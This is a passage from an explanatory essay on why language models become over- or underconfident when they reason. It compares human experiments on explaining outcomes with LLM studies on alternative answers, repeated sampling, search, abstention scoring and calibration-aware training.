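Every pair of explanations removed the bias, in either order. If the students had simply averaged their two explanations, those who explained a negative relationship and no relationship should have ended up at about 7, but their groups averaged 8.2 and 8.5. When students justified their ratings, those with two explanations mentioned more possible relationships than those with one (1.58 compared with 1.29), and they mentioned relationships they hadn't explained as often as ones they had. Hirt and Markman infer that a second explanation makes people realize that the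 outcome is open, so they consider further possibilities without being asked.

The second explanation undid the effect of the first, returning students to the belief of the group that explained nothing. That belief was itself wrong, because the material supported a rating of 7, so students were no more accurate than if they had explained nothing. Students in every group were also about equally confident in their ratings. By analogy, a model that is overconfident before it reasons could remain so even if considering alternatives completely undid the effect of its reasoning.

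The second study used an upcoming match between two fictional high school football teams. Even explaining two versions of the same team's victory, one narrow and one convincing, removed the bias from students' predictions. Their memory was still biased, however. They recalled a larger share of facts favoring that team than students who had explained nothing, which is hard to reconcile with the availability account.

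For the third study, 115 baseball fans predicted in the spring of 1993 whether Montreal would win its seven-team division. Most explained a Montreal victory first, and some then explained a victory by another team. Fans also rated how confident they were in their predictions about Montreal, from 0 to 13:

| Victories explained | Estimated chance for Montreal | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 8.1 |
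| Montreal | 69% | 9.5 |
| Montreal, then St. Louis | 45% | 7.8 |
| Montreal, then Chicago | 51% | 8.0 |
| Montreal, then a team of their choice | 45% | 7.5 |
| Montreal, then Florida | 64% | 9.2 |

Explaining a second winner removed the effect unless that winner was Florida, a new team that fans expected to finish last. The groups were small, at around twenty people each, but the differences are large. Fans who had explained a plausible rival also ranked Philadelphia about one place higher than fans who had explained only Montreal, though nobody had told them to consider Philadelphia. (It was leading the division at the time and went on to win it.)

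Explaining swayed knowledgeable fans less. Among fans who explained only a Montreal victory, those who scored higher on a baseball quiz rated a Montreal win less likely (the correlation between score and estimate was −0.41). If models behave similarly, explaining an answer would inflate their confidence most on the questions they know least about.

### Judging each answer separately

Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007) report in *Option fixation* that later researchers had difficulty replicating the 1980 results on listing reasons. They also describe a serious challenge to the idea of a one-sided search. If people's stated probabilities contain random error, or if the questions are unusually tricky, a test can show overconfidence even when people weigh the evidence fairly.

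Their own theory is that people quickly settle on the more familiar option, search memory for reasons why it is true, and hardly consider the other one. If so, people should become less confident when they have to judge each option by itself, as in a true-or-false test. The two ratings then need not add up to 100%, so the researchers rescaled them. With $C(A)$ as the rating of option A,

$$\text{confidence in A} = \frac{C(A)}{C(A) + C(B)}$$

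A person might rate one birthplace for Shakespeare as 90% likely and, on a separate screen, another as 40% likely. Shakespeare can't have been born in both places, and rescaling the ratings to add up to 100% lowers the first to 69%.

In the first experiment, 184 students answered 30 questions about personal finance. Students who rated the options separately were less confident and less overconfident than those who used the standard procedure. They also paid more attention to how plausible the alternative was. Among students who picked an answer before rating anything, replacing a plausible wrong option with a less plausible one raised confidence by 0.67 standard deviations with separate ratings and by 0.15 with the standard procedure.

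Some of the drop in confidence is an arithmetic effect of rescaling, which lowers the higher rating whenever the two add up to more than 100%. But they exceed 100% only because people find both options believable. When students rated one option above 75%, they also rated the other above 25% in 23% to 43% of cases, depending on the procedure.

A second experiment with 141 students added a group who had to assume each option in turn was true and explain why in writing. This group was the least overconfident, and on some questions was underconfident. Sieck and colleagues had predicted that overconfidence would fall, but their theory gives no reason for confidence to stop falling once it matches accuracy.

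Writing a full explanation of each option on its own screen worked better than adding one contrary reason to an answer already chosen, perhaps because it is a more demanding exercise. However, the two studies also used different questions and scored the answers differently.

In these experiments on knowledge questions, people could read the rival answer on the page. A closed-book question usually doesn't supply a rival answer, so the person or model has to come up with one. This isn't necessarily a disadvantage. Hirt and Markman cite a 1994 study in which Koehler found that people who generated their own hypotheses considered more alternatives, and were less overconfident, than people who evaluated someone else's hypotheses.

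### When alternatives backfire

Explaining why an implausible rival might win can leave people more confident in their original team than if they had considered no rival. Hirt, Kardes and Markman (2004), in *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives*, repeated the baseball study with professional basketball and analyzed data from 228 students who considered themselves knowledgeable about it. Students who explained why Portland might win its division thought a Portland win more likely than students who explained nothing. Also explaining why the Los Angeles Lakers, a strong team, might win brought the estimate for Portland back to about the level of students who explained nothing. Explaining instead why the Los Angeles Clippers, who were consistently awful, might win raised the estimate above the level produced by explaining Portland alone, whereas explaining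 a win for Florida in the baseball study had only failed to reduce the estimate for the original team.

Hirt and colleagues think people use difficulty as a clue. If they struggle to explain how the Clippers could win, they conclude that Portland has no real competition. This account fits Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker's 2002 experiment on the British–Gurkha war, in which considering two alternatives helped and considering ten backfired.

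The basketball study also tested whether the habit of considering alternatives carries over from one subject to another. After explaining why Portland might win the title, some students named either two or eight contenders for a football title or for the award of best television comedy. Students who named two found the task easier than those who named eight, and then gave Portland a lower chance of winning. The number of contenders reliably affected the Portland estimate only among students with a low "need for structure", meaning they were fairly comfortable with ambiguity.

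The students who tolerated ambiguity also responded most strongly to explaining a Lakers title. Their estimates for Portland fell below those of students who had explained nothing, so explaining a good alternative can also lead people to overcorrect.

The effect of difficulty may not carry over to language models. A model can write a tenth alternative as easily as a second, and it is unclear whether anything in it works like a feeling of effort. Implausible alternatives seem a more likely problem, because once a model runs out of believable candidates, it has to list silly ones, which make the first guess look better by comparison.

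### Removing the alternatives from a model's reasoning

The closest experiment on a language model removed alternatives instead of adding them. Yoon and colleagues took reasoning traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and had GPT-4.1 delete every passage that explored another answer or revisited an earlier step, leaving only the parts that directly supported the final answer. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B then read its edited trace and gave an answer and a confidence rating.

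One question was which country has the Order of the Elephant as its highest honor. The original trace starts with Denmark, goes through the possibilities that the order is British, Canadian, Swedish or Norwegian, and returns to Denmark. The edited trace contains only the statements that orders are honors and that this one is associated with Denmark and its royal family. The researchers read 100 edited traces and judged that all of them kept only supporting content and were faithful to the original.

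For comparison, they also made versions without hedging phrases and versions without the passage in which the model assesses its own confidence. On TriviaQA, the results were as follows:

| What the model read | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.763 |
| Without hedging phrases | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 |
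| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 |

With the alternatives removed from its reasoning trace, the model had a slightly higher expected calibration error (ECE) than with no reasoning. But its Brier score and AUROC were still better than with no reasoning, so the trace helped the model tell right answers from wrong ones. On NonambigQA, removing the alternatives raised ECE from 0.195 to 0.341, close to the 0.359 without reasoning.

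Adding ECE to accuracy again gives a rough estimate of the model's confidence:

| What the model read | Confidence, TriviaQA | Confidence, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | 85% | 82% |
| One-sided trace | 89% | 84% |
| Full trace | 77% | 69% |

By this estimate, reading a one-sided argument raised confidence by 2 to 5 points. Accuracy rose by about 3 to 4 points, so most of the extra confidence was justified. The full trace, with its alternatives, lowered confidence by 8 to 13 points compared with no reasoning. That pattern resembles the human experiments, where people believed more strongly in an outcome after explaining it, and less strongly again after explaining a second one.

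However, the editing removed more than the alternatives. In the example about the Order of the Elephant, GPT-4.1 also deleted the statements that the model was "fairly confident" but not fully sure. Removing hedging phrases alone raised ECE by 0.067 on both question sets, while removing the alternatives raised it by 0.119 on TriviaQA and 0.146 on NonambigQA. If the one-sided traces also lost most of their hedging, that loss could account for roughly half of the increase. The one-sided traces were also shorter, and no control condition removed the same amount of supporting text.

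AUROC is better evidence that the alternatives themselves mattered. It rose when the researchers removed only the hedging and fell when they removed the alternatives. Considering other answers, unlike hedging, therefore seems to give the model information about which of its answers are right.

### Examples of doubt and lists of guesses

If considering alternatives makes confidence more accurate, a model that doesn't normally do so might learn from examples. Yoon and colleagues put three traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-32B into the prompts of three ordinary models. They compared the results with a two-turn prompt, in which the model answers first and assesses its confidence in a second message. The table adds the standard one-turn prompt from the same study. All figures are for NonambigQA:

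| Model | ECE, standard | ECE, two-turn | ECE, with examples | AUROC, standard | AUROC, two-turn | AUROC, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.297 | 0.309 | 0.269 | 0.720 | 0.658 | 0.696 |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.246 | 0.338 | 0.126 | 0.643 | 0.573 | 0.715 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 0.302 | 0.326 | 0.279 | 0.721 | 0.670 | 0.759 |

The examples improved every model compared with the two-turn prompt, but these gains look larger because the two-turn prompt had a higher ECE and a lower AUROC than the standard prompt for all three models. Compared with the standard prompt, only GLM-4's improvement in ECE is large, and Qwen2.5's AUROC is slightly lower with the examples. On TriviaQA, the examples beat both prompts for all three models. The models may also have copied the examples' doubtful tone, not just the habit of considering other answers.

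Asking a model for several guesses, each with a probability, takes much less effort than writing out long examples. Katherine Tian and others studied such prompts in 2023, before reasoning models were common. The hope was that naming other candidates would make a model's confidence in its top answer more realistic. Yoon and colleagues asked four non-reasoning models for four candidates per question and took the one with the highest confidence as the answer. Calibration error (ECE) rose for every model on both TriviaQA and NonambigQA, and AUROC improved in only five of the eight cases.

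When GLM-4 had to list four candidate answers, its accuracy on NonambigQA fell from 64.0% to 55.4%, which more than accounts for the rise in its ECE from 0.246 to 0.319. Listing three alternatives barely lowered the model's estimated confidence in its first choice, from about 89% to 87%.

Mei and colleagues tried the same idea on reasoning models. They asked the models for five guesses and compared this with three other prompts: a plain request for an answer and a confidence rating, a request to think step by step, and a request to rate each step. On average, the prompt made little difference to accuracy or calibration. Mei and colleagues suggest that a prompt asking for reasoning adds nothing because these models reason by default.

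That explanation fits the step-by-step prompts better than the request for several guesses. The averages also combine four models, and four of the five question sets were multiple choice, with the alternative answers already listed. Only SimpleQA required the models to come up with alternatives themselves, so the results provide rather little evidence about closed-book questions.

The human experiments suggest why lists of guesses have so little effect. A model that writes four guesses in one response produces the last three with the first already in its context, and it doesn't have to explain why any of them would be true. Its task is closer to that of the volunteers who wrote one reason of each kind, and whose second reason often depended on the first, than to that of the students who explained each option separately.

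### Rival answers to a question about a date

The procedure of judging options separately would be easy to use on a model. Take the question of when John Mylopoulos became an AAAI fellow, and suppose that the model's first answer is 2005. The model generates some rival years, and a fresh copy then rates each year without seeing the others. With $c(b)$ as the rating of candidate $b$, the rescaled confidence in answer $a$ is

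$$\text{confidence in } a = \frac{c(a)}{\sum_{b} c(b)}$$

Suppose that the model rates 2005 as 80% likely. The table shows how the result depends on the rivals, with invented ratings:

| Rivals | Ratings of the rivals | Rescaled confidence in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 and 2008 | 60% and 60% | 40% |
| 2004, 2008 and "some other year" | 60%, 60% and 50% | 32% |
| 1920 and 1930 | 1% and 1% | 98% |

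In the first row, the ratings add up to 200%, though only one year can be right. The model rates any year in this period as plausible, which is a sign that it can't identify the correct one. 2005 and both alternatives are wrong (the correct year is 1993), but the alternatives are still useful because the model can support all three about equally well.

A user who accepts only answers with at least 50% confidence would now get "I don't know", which is better than 2005. The model can reach this result even if it never produces 1993 as an alternative. The procedure also lowers confidence in correct answers. If the model rates Cleisthenes as 95% likely to have set up the council of 500, and Solon and Pericles as 10% each, its confidence in Cleisthenes drops to 83%, which is still above the user's threshold.

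The last row of the table shows the same danger as the Clippers example. Nobody could have become an AAAI fellow in 1920, so alternatives like this get almost no confidence, and rescaling raises the confidence in 2005 from 80% to 98%. A model could produce such alternatives to support its first guess, or because it has run out of good candidates.

Rescaling also assumes that the right answer is on the list. The rescaled ratings of $k$ candidates add up to 100%, so the highest is at least $1/k$. With five candidates, the highest rating can't fall below 20%, even for a birthday the model never learned, where a guess has about a 0.3% chance of being right. Adding "some other year" as a candidate helps, but only if the model gives it a realistic rating.

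The hardest problem is that alternative answers can share the mistake behind the first guess. The trace from gpt-oss-20b included several years but ruled out the right one, based on the false claim that AAAI named its first fellows in 2001. Using separate copies of the model to rate the years would keep that claim out of the copies' input. But all the copies have the same parameters, so if the false date comes from training, they may well repeat the mistake.

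## Second looks, repeated sampling, evidence and training

A fresh copy of a model may still catch a mistake that arose in one reasoning trace. Other remedies include sampling the answer many times, using outside evidence and changing what training rewards.

### Checking the trace with a fresh copy

Mei and colleagues had a model answer a question and state its confidence. They then gave the reasoning trace to a fresh copy of the model, which rated its confidence in that answer. They didn't ask the copy for a new answer because unsure models tend to waver between options, and the researchers wanted the copy to focus on the reasoning.

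The instructions to the copy came in three versions. The table shows how ECE changed on average across o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Instruction to the copy | First rating visible | GPQA | StrategyQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason about the uncertainty | Yes | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Find flaws in the reasoning | Yes | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Find flaws in the reasoning | No | Lower | Slightly higher | Lower |

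With the neutral instruction, more ratings fell between 85% and 100%, and calibration got worse on SimpleQA, the only closed-book set. That fits the experiments on outside readers, in which small models accepted far more wrong answers after reading the trace. Telling the copy to find flaws reversed the effect, with an especially large improvement on SimpleQA.

The averages combine opposite results from different models. o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 became better calibrated, but Claude became clearly worse, especially on StrategyQA and SimpleQA. The share of its confidence ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled, while the share in almost every range below 80% fell. Claude started out the best calibrated of the three, which left it less room to improve but doesn't explain why it got worse. Mei and colleagues can only suggest that something in the closed model's implementation is responsible.

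It is also unclear whether the other two models found real flaws, because lowering every rating by the same amount can reduce an overconfident model's ECE too. Lowering ratings indiscriminately would also explain the slightly higher ECE on StrategyQA, where accuracy was already fairly high. The study has no ranking measure, so its results can't show whether the models detected real flaws or just lowered their ratings across the board.

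The second look requires another round of reasoning per question. It also needs access to the trace, so the researchers had to leave Gemini out.

### Agreement among repeated samples

Welch and colleagues also measured sample agreement in their vision-language models, using ten answers per question. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio, their measure of ranking, for Qwen3-VL-8B (higher is better):

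| Test set | Agreement, immediate answers | Agreement, prompted to reason | Agreement, reasoning-trained version | Answer-token probability, prompted to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 | 0.219 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 | 0.123 |
| OK-VQA | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 | 0.241 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 | 0.231 |

On three of the four test sets, agreement among sampled answers became more informative when the model reasoned, unlike answer-token probability. Taking the most common answer also improved accuracy a little, from 70.4% to 73.6% on MathVista and from 52.1% to 54.1% on OK-VQA.

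The gain on OK-VQA, the set closest to closed-book questions, is small. The answer-token probability of one immediate reply had a ratio of 0.525 there, slightly better than agreement among ten reasoned samples. By rank correlation with correctness, however, agreement did better (0.452, against 0.402 for the immediate reply). Agreement recovers much of the ranking accuracy that answer-token probability loses with reasoning, but on this set it adds little beyond that.

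Welch and colleagues call agreement reliable on every test set, which seems generous for the pet breeds, where its ratio halved with reasoning and ended barely above that of answer-token probability. Perhaps a model that mistakes one breed for another does so in every trace, because there is nothing to work out. Recalling the year of an award also involves nothing to work out, but OK-VQA, where agreement held up, depends partly on recall too.

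Checking whether repeated answers agree works best when a model is guessing and its guesses vary. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. If a model picked birthdays at random, ten samples would all differ 88% of the time, and the low agreement would be a clear warning.

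If a model has instead learned a false date and 95% of its traces end on it, all ten samples will match 60% of the time. The agreement shows only what the model usually says, which is wrong, and more samples just measure that tendency more precisely. Zhao and colleagues' information bound for long traces also covers repeated sampling, so a vote can't supply a fact that the model never stored. Reasoning may make the problem worse, since Althoubi found that wrong answers to mathematics problems matched more often with reasoning on.

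Comparing samples can still expose an error when they all share a false premise. If gpt-oss-20b always assumed that AAAI named its first fellows in 2001, it would never reach the right year for John Mylopoulos, but it might give 2004, 2005 and 2008 in different samples. The comparison fails only when the errors lead to the same answer.

Drawing ten samples also means generating ten full reasoning traces, which takes ten times as many tokens. The traces can run at the same time, so the user needn't wait ten times as long. Welch and colleagues suggest an alternative that takes less computation: asking the model whether its answer is correct and using the probability it gives to "yes". On OK-VQA, this worked nearly as well as agreement when they prompted the ordinary model to reason (0.441), but poorly in the reasoning-trained version (0.190).

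### Evidence from outside the model

A search tool can supply the missing fact. Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about hard-to-find information, with and without search, and increased the amount of reasoning in each case. With search, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0%, and false answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0% of all questions. Without search, the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, but its accuracy stayed the same and its false answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

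The answer rate hardly changed with search, rising from 57.8% to 61.0%, but the error rate among the answers fell from 29% to 13%.

This is one model on one set of questions, but the pairing makes it quite convincing that the same model can benefit from extra reasoning in one setting and be harmed by it in another. But a model that reasons for longer with a search tool probably also runs more searches, so the experiment can't show whether thinking longer about the *same* documents would help.

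Lacombe and colleagues report an even larger benefit from search when models predict the IPCC's confidence labels for climate statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted 48.7% of the labels correctly without search and 89.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted 45.0% correctly at its best reasoning budget without search, and 88.3% with search. The researchers conclude that models are limited more by a lack of the right evidence than by their ability to reason about it.

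A simpler explanation is that the search found the labels. The researchers built the test from complete sentences in IPCC reports, each ending with its label in parentheses, such as "(high confidence)". The reports are public, so a search for the sentence can return it with the hidden label still attached. The researchers discuss whether models had seen the reports in training but not whether search could retrieve them.

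The other scores make this explanation more plausible. We'd expect a jump to almost 90% if the model could often look the label up. The wording of a statement seems to reveal rather little about its label, since a small model that the researchers trained on thousands of labeled statements from the same reports predicted only 53.7% of the labels correctly.

That would be fine for someone who wants to know what the IPCC concluded, but it would not show that a model judges scientific uncertainty better after reading the evidence. Repeating the test with the IPCC reports blocked from the search results would show whether it does.

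Search can also return nothing useful, and the model must then either guess or decline to answer, as it would without search. Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary tests still reward guessing in that case.

### Giving credit for "I don't know"

Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model scores at least as well by guessing as by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but could still score an abstention below an answer containing false claims.

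They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If a model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so the model should answer only if it is more confident than the target.

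The rule changes the verdict on some earlier results. When Zhao and colleagues turned on reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash, it gave about 10 more right answers and 19 more false ones per 100 SimpleQA questions. The table shows what that would do to its score:

| Confidence target | Penalty for a false answer | Change in score per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary grading) | 0 | +10 |
| 50% | 1 | −9 |
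| 75% | 3 | −47 |
| 90% | 9 | −161 |

Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but their formula gives 3. Gemini was not told about any such penalty, and it might have abstained more often if it had been.

Stating the target matters because different uses call for different amounts of caution. When the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores best depends on the penalty, but a single model can in principle score best under every penalty if the instructions state it.

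The proposal changes the incentive to guess, but it can't make a model's confidence accurate. In the comparison by Zeng and colleagues, small reasoning models stated roughly 70% confidence in answers that were right about 3% of the time. If they acted on that confidence, they would still answer under a 50% confidence target.

Training a model to follow a stated confidence target has also been difficult. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), earlier training methods that reward abstention teach a single attitude to risk, and a previous attempt to train on stated targets didn't make the model behave differently for different targets. The paper proposes a method meant to solve this.

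### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach trains the model to state its chances correctly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason, answer, analyze its uncertainty and then state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $Z$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = Z - (q - Z)^2$$

The first term is the usual reward for being right, and the second subtracts the Brier penalty. A wrong answer with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while the same answer with 10% confidence earns −0.01. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out to

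$$E[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model does best by choosing the answer with the highest $p$ and stating its true chance of being correct, $q = p$. The reward for correctness is necessary because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence.

The logarithmic score, another common penalty for inaccurate confidence, doesn't work here because it has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, an answer that has an even chance of being right would earn $0.5 - 0.693 = -0.193$ on average at the best possible confidence. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would earn 0.

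Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so that some questions couldn't be answered from the text. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other sets, which included TriviaQA and SimpleQA as well as mathematics and science:

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
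|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the usual reward, the model's stated confidence on the other sets distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The combined reward made the stated confidence much more informative, with almost no loss of accuracy. Both AUROC and ECE improved, so the model did more than lower every rating.

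Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis of uncertainty. When the researchers told the trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA was still only 0.09. Adding the analysis to the ordinarily trained model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. In the trained model, the analysis made confidence more accurate but more than doubled response length, from 113 to 249 tokens. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the model's stated confidence in the reasoning process itself.

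The results are weaker for questions unlike those in training. An ECE of 0.21 is still high, and the trained model sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. HotpotQA also makes uncertainty fairly easy to notice, because the prompt shows when a paragraph is missing, whereas a closed-book question doesn't show whether the model has stored the answer.

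This reward doesn't directly discourage fabricated facts, either. A random guess at a birthday, stated with 0.3% confidence, has an expected reward just above zero, so training doesn't teach the model to withhold it. Someone has to set a confidence cutoff below which the user sees "I don't know" instead.

### Using direct answers to restrain reasoning

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues, who had found that Qwen3 models lose some correct trivia answers when they reason, proposed a way to train that tendency out. It builds on a common form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of responses to each question and compares every reward with the group's average:

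$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Normally, all the responses in a group contain reasoning, but Wang and colleagues use six responses with reasoning and two direct answers from the same model. Each response earns +1 if its answer is right and −1 otherwise, plus a tiny bonus if it is formatted correctly.

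Suppose all six reasoned responses are wrong and both direct answers are right. If the group contained only the six reasoned responses, the model would learn nothing from it, because every reward would equal the average. With the direct answers included, the average is −0.5. Each reasoned response then gets an $A_i$ of about −0.58 and each direct answer about 1.73, so training discourages the reasoning that led away from the right answer.

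In one example, without reasoning, Qwen3 correctly answered that Australia administers Christmas Island. With reasoning, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. After the new training, it reasoned and answered Australia.

Average accuracy on six sets of factual questions rose modestly:

| Model | Reasoning, before training | Ordinary training with reasoning | Training with direct answers in the group |
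|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.81% | 23.31% | 25.49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.59% | 27.92% | 29.57% |

The method requires no extra computation when someone uses the trained model, and accuracy on competition mathematics rose slightly. However, the method depends on choosing training questions where reasoning clearly helps or clearly hurts. With randomly chosen questions, Qwen3-4B averaged 22.85%, about the same as before training.

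The reward is also the same for "I don't know" as for a false answer, an incentive that Kalai and colleagues criticize. The main results give only accuracy, so we can't tell whether the model fabricates fewer facts or just guesses better. On SimpleQA, the trained 4-billion-parameter model answered 6.73% of questions correctly, up from 3.98%, so most of its remaining answers could still be false.

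### False statements that training reinforces

Rewarding only the final answer can also reinforce false statements, because a trace that contains them may still end correctly, and training then makes the whole trace more likely. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, November 2026) tested whether models remember those statements.

They trained six open-weight models on questions from TriviaQA and from QuALITY, a set of questions about long articles and stories. When a trace led to the right answer, they extracted a false statement from it and turned it into a multiple-choice question with three other options. They then checked how often the model picked its own false statement before and after that point in training. For a false statement $h$ that the model wrote at step $p$ of $T$, the memorization score is

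$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{t=p+1}^{T} a(M_t, h) - a(M_p, h)$$

where $M_t$ is the model at step $t$, and $a$ is 1 if the model picks $h$ and 0 if it doesn't. For comparison, the researchers did the same with false statements from traces about questions they never used in training.

After training, models picked the rewarded false statements 4.83 percentage points more often, compared with 0.17 points for the unrewarded ones. When "None of the above" replaced one of the options, models chose it 7.23 points less often after training that rewarded the false statement. Penalizing the model for differing too much from the original, a common safeguard, reduced the memorization score on QuALITY by only about half a point.

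The effect was strongest for difficult questions, probably because of how the training compares responses. A correct response has an $A_i$ of about 2.65 if it is the only one right out of eight, but only 0.38 if seven are right. Training therefore reinforces a false statement much more strongly when it appears in the reasoning of the only correct response. A model is also most likely to invent something in its reasoning when the question is hard.

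Models memorized false statements about as strongly when the trace later retracted them as when it didn't, with scores differing by at most 0.18 points in any model. Considering and rejecting alternative answers makes a model's confidence more accurate when it answers a question, but if training rewards the whole trace, the model may also learn the answers it rejected. Similarly, some people in the eyewitness experiments came to remember an invented prank that they had earlier rejected.

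Atmakuru and Goyal had models pick statements from a list, and they don't claim that the resulting scores measure how often a model would volunteer a false one. They did find that the probability of generating the false statements in response to the original question also rose sharply after the reward. If such a statement later turned up in most of a model's traces, repeated sampling would make it look well supported.

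Checking every sentence of a trace during training might prevent this, but it would take a lot of resources. Atmakuru and Goyal also warn that penalizing every false statement could train the model to stop trying out possibilities.
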